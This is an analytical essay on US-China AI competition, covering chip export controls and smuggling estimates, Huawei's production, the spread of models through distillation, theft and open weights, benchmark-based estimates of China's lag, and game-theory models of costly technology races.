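The Bureau responded in January 2025 by requiring foundries to presume that any logic chip made with a fairly modern process was a controlled AI chip. If the designer was not on an American approved list, the foundry or an approved packaging company could still clear the chip by certifying that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors (Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion). But a Chinese firm could set up a shell company in Southeast Asia and divide a large processor into smaller chips that each passed the test, as Lee (2026) explains in *US Closes AI-Chip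 "Fast Track" Through Southeast Asia*, a report in South Korea's Electronic Times. The new rule removes the transistor test for designers from China, other countries of concern and the five added countries, so these designers now need American approval.

The rule still leaves gaps. It governs exports, so it does not stop a Chinese company from building a data centre in the United States and using it from Beijing. Whether it applies also depends on what the seller knows, which gives dishonest customers a reason to hide who owns them. And the H200 policy remains in place, so a Chinese firm may be able to buy, under licence, chips that it would need another licence to rent.

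The rule came out during a scandal. *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, recounts reports that the Commerce Department had paused an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau. Megaspeed is a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department blacklisted it and six other companies in Southeast Asia on 23 November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month but had returned by 4 December. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule.

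### Counting smuggled and rented chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. In 2025, CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry and sells its data to subscribers, gives a much larger figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), its analysis of 4 December, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, that would be around a million chips. The number would be lower if some were newer chips, which use more power.

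SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China, and treats much of the shortfall as smuggling. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate because it relies on private sources and a database that the firm sells. The firm also benefits commercially when people believe official figures miss something large.

Part of its evidence is public, however. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. If a server made in Taiwan reaches China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import from Taiwan. The server's owner has little reason to hide it from Chinese customs, since the sale breaks American law but not necessarily Chinese law.

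The mismatch alone does not prove smuggling, because ordinary servers take the same route legally. But Nanos and colleagues find that servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, about the price of a server with eight advanced Nvidia chips and far more than that of an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues estimate the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If a server costs $400,000 and holds eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips, or roughly a fifth of the million implied by the 1.5-gigawatt figure. The rest would have to come from earlier years and other routes. They believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

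The public trade data thus make large-scale smuggling very likely, but they do not confirm the full 1.5 gigawatts.

These figures omit rented compute, because trade statistics can record a server's arrival in Malaysia but not who uses it. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that found giant Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies. Parekh points out that the American government had chosen to allow most of this.

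The November rule seems to have affected this business quickly. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Banks had also paused related loans. Sellers may be waiting to learn how the licensing will work, so a halt in the first two weeks is weak evidence of what will happen over a year.

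### What China makes for itself

Most of Huawei's Ascend AI processors now come from SMIC, a Chinese foundry. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it uses older ones that work with 193-nanometre light and prints the finest layers in several passes. Each pass takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last, so production is slower and more of the chips are faulty. By 2023 SMIC could make a type of chip that TSMC had introduced in 2018, and it has improved its process since.

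The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, has about 80 percent of the rated arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, but reportedly achieved only about 60 percent of the H100's performance when running models. Huawei has published plans to release the Ascend 960 in late 2027, which would roughly match the H100 on 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022, so Huawei would be about five years behind on this measure if it keeps to its schedule.

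Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 Ascend chips and has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system, but uses almost four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so the higher consumption may matter less than the number of chips each system needs.

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output vary widely. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Some analysts put its 2025 output much higher than 200,000, partly because Huawei had stockpiled silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea. A stockpile can cover a shortage for a year or two, but once it runs out, Chinese firms have to make enough high-bandwidth memory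 themselves. A lack of memory could then limit production even if SMIC makes enough processors.

China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. China will probably need less than the two decades ASML took, because its team knows that the method works and includes former ASML engineers with tacit knowledge of it. Still, much of the difficulty lies in getting from a working light source to a machine that prints millions of good chips.

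Beijing has meanwhile discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips that the United States allows them to buy. Soon after the United States let H20 sales resume in 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. They later told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia product and ordered state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. When the United States opened H200 sales in January 2026, Chinese customs officials reportedly said at first that the chips could not enter the country. Chinese companies still rented American compute abroad, so the government seems to have wanted them to have the compute while Chinese chipmakers filled as many domestic orders as they could.

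Mills reports that Chinese firms supplied 41 percent of the AI accelerator servers in the Chinese market in 2025. Nvidia's share had fallen to 55 percent, from about 95 percent in 2022. Market share does not measure computing power, however, and the Chinese share can rise because Nvidia sells less, even if Chinese factories make no more. By May 2026 Nvidia was leaving Chinese data centres out of its sales forecast.

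China has a choke point of its own in rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. It mines most of the world's supply and refines an even larger share. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on them, then suspended many of these within weeks as part of a truce with the United States. Any American government that tightens chip controls has to consider that China could restrict rare earth exports again.

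### How large the compute gap could become

Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. It models two American policies. In the transactional scenario, the United States lets Chinese firms rent compute from large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the United States enforces the controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The ratios between the two countries' compute in 2030 depend on how well China expands its own chip production.

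| American policy | US compute as a multiple of China's, 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If total American compute in 2027 is the same in both scenarios, Chinese firms would have about 14 percent of that amount under the transactional policy and about 8 percent under the strict one. Strict enforcement would therefore cut their compute by roughly two fifths.

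Rhodium Group's range for 2030 looks enormous partly because it comes from dividing by small numbers. Strict enforcement cuts China's compute from 20 percent of the American total to about 6 percent if Chinese production is weak, and from about 33 percent to 20 percent if it is strong. In both cases, the cut equals 13 or 14 percent of the American total. Moving from weak to strong production adds about the same amount, so in these estimates Chinese production matters about as much as American enforcement by 2030.

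The table treats US controls and Chinese chip production as independent, but the main dispute over controls is whether one affects the other. Suppose strict controls caused China to expand chipmaking, and a transactional policy would have prevented it. The 2030 comparison would then be between strict controls with strong production and a transactional policy with weak production, and the ratio is 5 in both cases. Strict controls would have given the United States a larger lead in 2027 but no additional lead by 2030. If China expands production just as fast either way, strict controls raise the 2030 ratio from 3 to 5.

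Rhodium Group thinks the United States will most likely follow a muddled course between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who influences the White House will keep it from committing to either. The ratios also compare national totals, so a country with a seventh of the compute could still give one laboratory as much as a leading American company uses for a single model, if it were willing to leave its other firms short of compute.

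### Buying time or building a competitor

Supporters of strict controls, among them the AI company Anthropic, care most about the next few years. They expect recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, to soon reach the point where models develop their successors without human help. If that happens within months and gives the leader a decisive advantage, a ratio of 12 in 2027 is worth far more than a good ratio in 2030. Rhodium Group adds a second argument, that the United States may want to slow its own most dangerous work but can safely do so only if China slows down too.

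They also doubt that sales would keep China dependent. China was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before October 2022, and it turned away American chips it was offered. On this view, Chinese chipmakers already have all the customers they can serve, and their output is limited by shortages of chipmaking machines and memory. Selling China more H200s would therefore add to its compute without reducing Chinese production.

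Opponents such as Huang regard self-improving AI as one more step in ordinary development, so they give more weight to the competitive position in 2030 and afterwards. They argue that controls gave Huawei captive customers, who have to rewrite their software for its chips and then have less reason to return to Nvidia. They also argue that controls reduce American influence, because the United States can monitor a Chinese company that rents from an American cloud firm and cut it off in a crisis, but can't do either to a company with its own Ascend chips.

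Supporters of the controls have the better argument for the next two or three years. Extra demand for Chinese chips cannot quickly produce an EUV machine or a memory factory, and Beijing's behaviour suggests that it will pursue self-reliance whatever the United States sells. The opponents' argument gets stronger over time, because steady orders pay for the engineers and repeated attempts that eventually produce better machines. It is also stronger when chips get past the controls, because Chinese chipmakers then gain a protected market while Chinese AI companies still get many of the American chips they need.

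Chinese production figures could help settle the dispute if analysts measured total computing power, not just the number of chips. If SMIC and the memory makers ran at full capacity both when American chips were easy to get and when they were scarce, the controls did little to increase output in the short run. If Chinese companies cancelled Ascend orders whenever the United States relaxed its rules, opponents of the controls would have good evidence that sales of American chips hold Huawei back. The H20 and H200 decisions offer two natural tests, although Beijing's restrictions make the results of both hard to interpret.

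The 17 February deadline offers another test. If the rule works, the price of renting Nvidia chips inside China should rise, smugglers should be able to charge more, and Chinese developers should train fewer large models or release them later. If prices barely move, Chinese firms have probably found other suppliers. The claim about influence is harder to test, but the case for it would be much stronger if China had made a concession to keep its access to American compute.

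## How AI models and methods reach a rival

Chinese AI developers have much less compute than American ones, yet since 2023 their best models have usually been less than a year behind. Chip controls do little to stop ideas, finished models and experienced people from crossing borders.

### The spread of models like GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, then the largest language model of its kind, in May 2020. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), Ben Cottier traced how other developers acquired similar models. Cottier collected dates and estimated training costs for models of about GPT-3's size and ability, then studied several in detail to find out what had helped or delayed their developers.

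Google's sister company DeepMind was the first to follow. It finished training a larger model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it until a year later. The South Korean company Naver announced its own version in May 2021. Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and gave researchers the result in May 2022. Two months later an international group released BLOOM, which anyone could download. The lag was therefore seven months for a rich laboratory and more than two years for the public.

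Cottier concluded that the cost of compute held imitators back most, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train a model across many chips. Free training software and compute donated by sponsors helped imitators. Cottier also estimated that GPT-3 brought forward similar work at Google and DeepMind by about six months, with a 90 percent range of one to 18 months. The range is wide because nobody can observe what those laboratories would have done without GPT-3.

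Imitators now face higher costs and more secrecy than GPT-3's first imitators did. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Even at the lower rate, it would increase 64-fold in six years. The leading American companies also publish much less about their methods than OpenAI did in 2020. But developers today can start from someone else's open-weight model or train on the answers of a much better one, which GPT-3's first imitators could not do.

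### Published research

Publishing a research paper makes its ideas available to every developer at once. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and Chinese companies have built on it since. But a paper rarely includes the cleaned training data or the many small settings that a team found by trial and error, so a reader may need months of experiments, and the compute to run them, to get the idea working.

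Chinese developers publish a great deal of their own research. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Moonshot built Kimi K3 with design changes it had already described in papers, and that these changes made training about 2.5 times as efficient. *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, an essay in Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, attributes K3's success to good execution in known areas such as data and algorithms.

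A leader can slow this route by keeping its methods secret. But it then loses the improvements that outsiders would have made, and some researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Secrecy in California also doesn't stop Chinese companies from learning from each other's papers.

### Open-weight releases

An open-weight release gives the recipient a working model as soon as the download finishes. The download does not include the training data, so the recipient may still be unable to build a successor.

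The developer can attach a licence to a model, but the terms are unlikely to restrain a rival state. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot's licence for K3 permits use, modification and distribution, but requires a separate agreement with some companies that sell access to the model. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, yet Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on an early version.

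After release, the developer can no longer monitor or ban users, and users can remove the model's safeguards. The only reliable way to slow this route is to delay or cancel the release.

Most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so publishing weights mainly spreads Chinese work to the rest of the world. It still helps China catch up, because a Chinese company that falls behind can start from a domestic competitor's model.

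### Distillation

Distillation trains one model on another's answers to many questions. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The model being trained learns skills such as working through a problem or using a software tool. Distillation does not copy the other model's weights, and the model being trained has to be fairly capable already to benefit.

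In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June, it told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had had another 28.8 million in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic had intercepted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges by its own count, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

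These exchanges contain far less text than developers use to train a leading model. At 1,000 words each, 200 million exchanges would total 200 billion words, compared with well over ten trillion for a leading model. Distillation therefore cannot replace the first and longest stage of training. It is most useful in the later stages, when a developer teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks, because a smaller number of good examples can make a big difference there.

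Rivals can copy a model soon after its release. According to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek model, both released in October 2026, had benefited from distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. But the American companies that supplied much of the public evidence compete with the firms they accuse, and the number of exchanges with their models does not show how much the accused firms' models improved. The News International reports an internal estimate by DeepSeek researchers, who thought their lag of roughly three to six months could grow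 to nine if they lost distillation completely. If they are right, distillation shortens their lag by three to six months, which is a lot in this field but hardly enough to make it the core of their strategy.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats K3's poor results in hacking tests as support for the allegations. These results are weak evidence, because Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into ordinary programming.

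### Theft of weights and methods

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities its owner has never offered to the public. Stolen documents about methods take longer to use but can help with every later model.

No government or company has publicly confirmed that a rival state stole the weights of a leading American model, but smaller incidents show that the risk is real. In 2023 Meta released the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. The same year a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took details of the company's work. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was working with Chinese firms.

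A successful theft might stay secret for years, as some Manhattan Project espionage did, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened.

Companies can protect weights by limiting how many people and machines can reach them and how fast data can leave the building. At ten megabits a second, copying out a file of 2.8 trillion bytes, about the size of K3, would take 26 days, which gives security staff time to notice. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to attack model weights and concluded that protecting them from the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. The US government has few general rules on protecting weights, because it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have covered some of them.

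### Staff who change employers

An experienced researcher can tell a new employer which approaches failed, information that papers rarely include. The new employer can benefit within weeks. In 2025 ByteDance hired a senior Google researcher to lead its work on AI models, and Tencent hired a well-known researcher from OpenAI.

American companies can slow the spread of methods through departing employees by paying well and suing over trade secrets. California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. The government can refuse visas to Chinese researchers, but that may send home people who would have stayed.

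China also depends less on staff returning from abroad than it once did. A 2025 study by Stanford University's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China.

### Independent rediscovery

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI hid most of the reasoning from users and did not publish the training method. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a paper explaining how it worked.

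R1 may not have been fully independent, since the NSA, CISA and FBI claim that DeepSeek distilled American models to train it. But OpenAI's announcement had already shown every competitor which line of research to pursue, and no safeguard on the model could have prevented that. A leader can slow rediscovery by keeping the result secret as well as the method, but this is hard for a company that needs customers. A shortage of compute also slows rediscovery, because the rival can run fewer experiments.

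### How CAISI turns test scores into months

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then combined the results with a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. The method gives each model one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty, and assumes that:

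chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, weighting the five fields equally. It then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. It should therefore solve 93 percent of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance.

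The last step converts points into time. CAISI plotted 35 models by release date and ability, using 16 benchmarks in all, and drew one trend line for the leading American models and another for the leading Chinese ones. The Chinese line runs about eight months behind. Consistent with that gap, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The choice of tests matters far more than the statistical error. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose by about 57 points a month, so CAISI's 28-point margin of error for V4 Pro equals about two weeks of progress. But on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI picked its tests before it saw the results, and two of them use private tasks, so a developer cannot easily train for them. On one of these two, which involves rewriting programs in another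 language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

CAISI had found a similar pattern in November 2025 with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model. Kimi scored 93 percent to GPT-5's 92 on one mathematics test, but 56 percent to GPT-5's 63 on a test of fixing faults in real software. CAISI did not express that gap in months.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, covers only hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them.

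Several other estimates do give the gap in months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applies the same method to a later Chinese model. Britain's AISI did its own study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and has compared Chinese models with American ones and open-weight models with closed ones.

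| Estimate by | What it compares with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, all fields | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, hacking only | About 4 months |
| AISI | Best open-weight models in 2026, hacking only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
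| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Perhaps 3 to 5 months |

As the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, these figures measure how long ago the leader reached the rival's current level. The rival could take much longer than that to reach the leader's present level if the leader has sped up.

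Release dates also distort the figures. The measured lag is short on the day a Chinese company releases a model and grows until the next release. A company that releases a major model every six months can therefore seem to fall behind and catch up twice a year, even if its underlying pace is constant.

### Why some gaps look smaller

Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (April 2026) reported a gap of only 2.7 percent between US and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. The figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Arena turns these choices into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. If the top model has 1,500 points, a 2.7 percent gap is about 40 points, which means people would prefer its answers to the other model's about 56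 percent of the time.

A percentage gap between such ratings means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, its predictions would stay the same but the gap would fall to 1.6 percent. Many of the questions people ask are also easy enough for both models to answer well, which hides differences on harder work.

Tests weighted towards programming also often favour Chinese models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the best public American models in Arena's contest for building web pages. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the overall gap between American and Chinese models at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, after GLM-5.2 reached the top of a coding ranking. Developers work hard on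 programming because customers pay for it and computers can check the results. But GLM-5.2 scored only 42 percent on CAISI's private programming test, far below Anthropic's older Opus 4.6, so some of its success probably came from preparing for well-known public tests.

Estimates of the American lead changed sharply within a few months. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described the lead as apparently down to weeks. In early October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), an article in a state newspaper, put the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. At the end of that month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis added harder and less public tasks to its index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was no worse than before, but its rank fell from fourth in the world to twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according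 to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American AI models ahead again?") (祁, 2026).

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, gives an example from spring 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, slightly outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, so the public gap was under two months. But in February Anthropic already had a much stronger unreleased model, Mythos, and counting it would make the gap about six months. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, although the commenter guesses that Moonshot releases its models within a few weeks of finishing them. Unreleased models matter more to a government that fears what a rival's laboratories can do in private.

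### Attempts to close the routes in 2026

American companies took most of the action against distillation themselves. In October, for example, Anthropic introduced new safeguards, including limits on how users can alter the conversation history (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

The government mostly issued warnings. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel approved in June adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the main American trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October it had not listed any company for distillation.

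The safeguards show some signs of working. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because distillation had become harder, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai instead released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three times the size. But the October reports about GPT-6 Astra suggest that distillation was still possible that autumn. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) had doubted in July that the United States could stop it.

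The most drastic measure was an export-control order against an American company, Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department required it to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The models became available again on 1 July.

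Nobody has shown that the order slowed China. Anthropic already barred Chinese customers, and those who used Claude anyway hid their identities. The two models were also unavailable for less than three weeks, a short interruption for a developer several months behind, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The order probably had more effect on American allies, who learned that they could lose access to a model overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski advise such countries to keep open-weight models in reserve, and many of the best are Chinese.

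### What spreads quickly and what does not

Published weights spread in hours and published ideas in days, though a developer may need months to make an idea work. Distillation takes somewhat longer, and a leader can make it slower and more expensive. A developer that uses all three still needs thousands of chips and people who can keep those chips working together.

That skill is hard to learn without practice. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 16,000 chips, faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, roughly once every three hours. Meta's engineers had to find each fault and restart without losing much progress. Meta published these figures, but readers without a large cluster of chips cannot practise fixing such faults. China's leading companies already have many engineers with this skill, so a lack of it is a much bigger barrier for countries that have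 never trained a large model.

Compute spreads most slowly. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for leading AI systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and China's share is much smaller. People who spoke to The Business Times said Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before, the longer wait would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag. Each model would probably also start further behind, because the company would have less compute to train it.

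## Why opposed interests make costly races rational

Denial slows a rival but seldom stops it, so the leading state also has to decide how fast to develop the technology. Moving faster costs money, and it adds danger if it means skipping tests. Two governments can both understand this and still race, because each hopes to gain partly at the other's expense.

### A race between two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to race for a new technology or hold back. A state that races gains an advantage worth *a*, such as military strength or bargaining power, and its rival loses the same amount. Racing costs the racer *c*. It also adds a chance *h* of a disaster in which each state would lose *L*, so it adds *hL* to each state's expected losses.

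Racing therefore changes the racer's own result by a − c − hL and its rival's by −a − hL. A government that looks only at its own result races when *a* is greater than c + hL. But it may also dislike its rival's gains. Suppose it values an outcome at its own result minus *k* times the rival's. If *k* is 0, it doesn't care how the rival does. If *k* is 1, it minds a rival's gain as much as an equal loss of its own, and the contest is zero-sum. The value of racing is then:

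(a − c − hL) − k(−a − hL) = (1 + k)a − c − (1 − k)hL

Racing is the better choice when this is positive:

(1 + k)a > c + (1 − k)hL

If the inequality holds, the state should race whatever the rival does. A rival that races gains an advantage and creates a danger of its own, but both harm the state whether or not it races too, so the rival's choice does not appear in the inequality.

If a = 10, c = 4 and hL = 20, the inequality becomes 10 + 10k > 24 − 20k, so racing is the better choice once *k* exceeds 14/30, or about 0.47. The values of a, c and hL are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The table lists each state's own result first and its rival's second.

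| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0, 0 | −30, −14 |
| State races | −14, −30 | −44, −44 |

When *k* is 0, neither state races, because a state always loses 14 by racing. When *k* is 0.5, a state that races alone loses 14 but counts its rival's loss of 30 as worth 15, for a net gain of 1. Both states reason this way, so both race and each loses 44. After counting half its rival's loss as a gain, each state values this outcome at −22, which is worse than if neither had raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated.

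At k = 1 the shared disaster drops out of the inequality, because it hurts both sides equally. Racing is then rational whenever 2a is greater than *c*, however bad the disaster would be. The two states also have nothing to negotiate about, since any agreement that pleases one must displease the other by the same amount.

When *k* is below 1, a large enough disaster does deter racing. If hL is 200 instead of 20, *k* has to exceed 0.92 for a state to gain by racing. But even states with no ill will can race if the danger is small. With hL at 3 and *k* at 0, a state that races gains 10 and loses 7. Both race, their advantages cancel out, and each ends up 10 worse off than if neither had raced.

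Adding the two dangers is only an approximation, because a disaster that ruins both states can happen only once. Suppose *h* is 50 percent and *L* is 40, so that hL is still 20. If the rival is already racing, the state's own race raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 percent, which adds an expected loss of 10 rather than 20. A state with a *k* of 0.3 would then hold back if its rival held back, but race if its rival raced. This correction hardly matters when *h* is small.

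### How much each side spends

So far racing has had a fixed price, but a state can usually improve its chances by spending more. The economist Gordon Tullock studied contests in which a player's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. If one player spends *x* and the other *y* on a prize worth *V*, the first player expects:

V × x/(x + y) − x

Suppose two players compete for a prize worth V dollars. If one spends x dollars and the other spends y, the first has an x/(x + y) chance of winning. An extra dollar raises that chance by y/(x + y)², so the first player keeps spending until V × y/(x + y)² equals 1. When both players spend the same amount, this gives x = V/4. Together they spend half the value of the prize, and each has an even chance of winning, just as it would have if both had spent one dollar.

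Opposed interests make players spend more. If each player also loses kV when its rival wins, winning is worth (1 + k)V more to it than losing, so each spends (1 + k)V/4. At k = 1, the two together spend V, the full value of the prize.

In an all-pay auction between two players, the higher bidder wins for certain and both pay their bids. A predictable bid is unsafe because a rival could bid slightly more. In equilibrium, each player therefore bids at random, with every amount from zero to the prize's value, *V*, equally likely. A bid of *x* wins with probability *x/V*, so its expected winnings equal the bid. Each player spends *V/2* on average, so their combined spending averages *V*, and about half the time it exceeds *V*.

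Tullock's contest better fits a race in which money improves the odds but luck matters, while the all-pay auction is closer to one in which a tiny lead decides the outcome. Both models probably overstate the waste, because a losing state keeps some of what it bought. Two decades after the Soviet Moon programme failed, for example, an American company bought some of its rocket engines.

In 1971, the economist Martin Shubik described an auction that explains why a losing state may keep spending. The seller offers a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their own bid and gets nothing. Suppose one person has bid 95 cents and another bids a dollar. The first loses 95 cents by stopping, but only five cents by bidding $1.05 and winning. The second then faces the same choice. Shubik reported that the two bidders often paid three to five dollars between them.

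A careful bidder can avoid this if each bidder knows how much the other can spend. The political scientist Barry O'Neill worked out the solution in 1986. Suppose bids rise in steps of five cents and each bidder has $2.50. Someone who has bid $1.55 would gain by raising to $2.50, because the extra 95 cents wins a dollar, so a rival who has bid less has no reason to continue. Someone who opens at 60 cents would likewise gain by jumping to $1.55, so the opponent should drop out at once. States rarely know each other's limits this well, and a government's limit can change after it has spent a great deal.

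People in experiments often spend more than the theory predicts. In *Experimental Comparison of Multi-Stage and One-Stage Contests* (2010), Roman Sheremeta had students compete in groups of four, under Tullock's rule, for a prize of 120 units of laboratory money. Theory predicts that each student will spend 22.5 units, but they spent about 34 on average, so a typical group spent about 136 on a prize worth 120. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, around 40 percent of the students still spent something trying to win. Some people evidently value winning for its own sake. A finance ministry might be more careful than a student with a few dollars at stake, but governments also care about prestige.

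### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

International-relations scholars have argued about the size of *k* since the 1980s, mostly without that notation. They ask whether states pursue absolute gains, which make them better off, or relative gains, which make them better off than their rivals.

Joseph Grieco, a leading realist, argued that a state will turn down a profitable agreement if its partner would gain much more and could later turn that gain into military or bargaining power. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes, gives his formula. If *V* is the state's own gain, *W* its partner's and *g* its sensitivity to the gap, the agreement is worth:

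V − g(W − V)

Dividing by 1 + *g* turns this into the measure used above, with *k* = *g*/(1 + *g*). A state that minds a gap of one unit as much as it values a gain of one unit has a *g* of 1 and so a *k* of 0.5, which is enough to start the race in the example. But *k* reaches 1 only if *g* is infinite, so even a very suspicious state in Grieco's formula gives some weight to a shared disaster.

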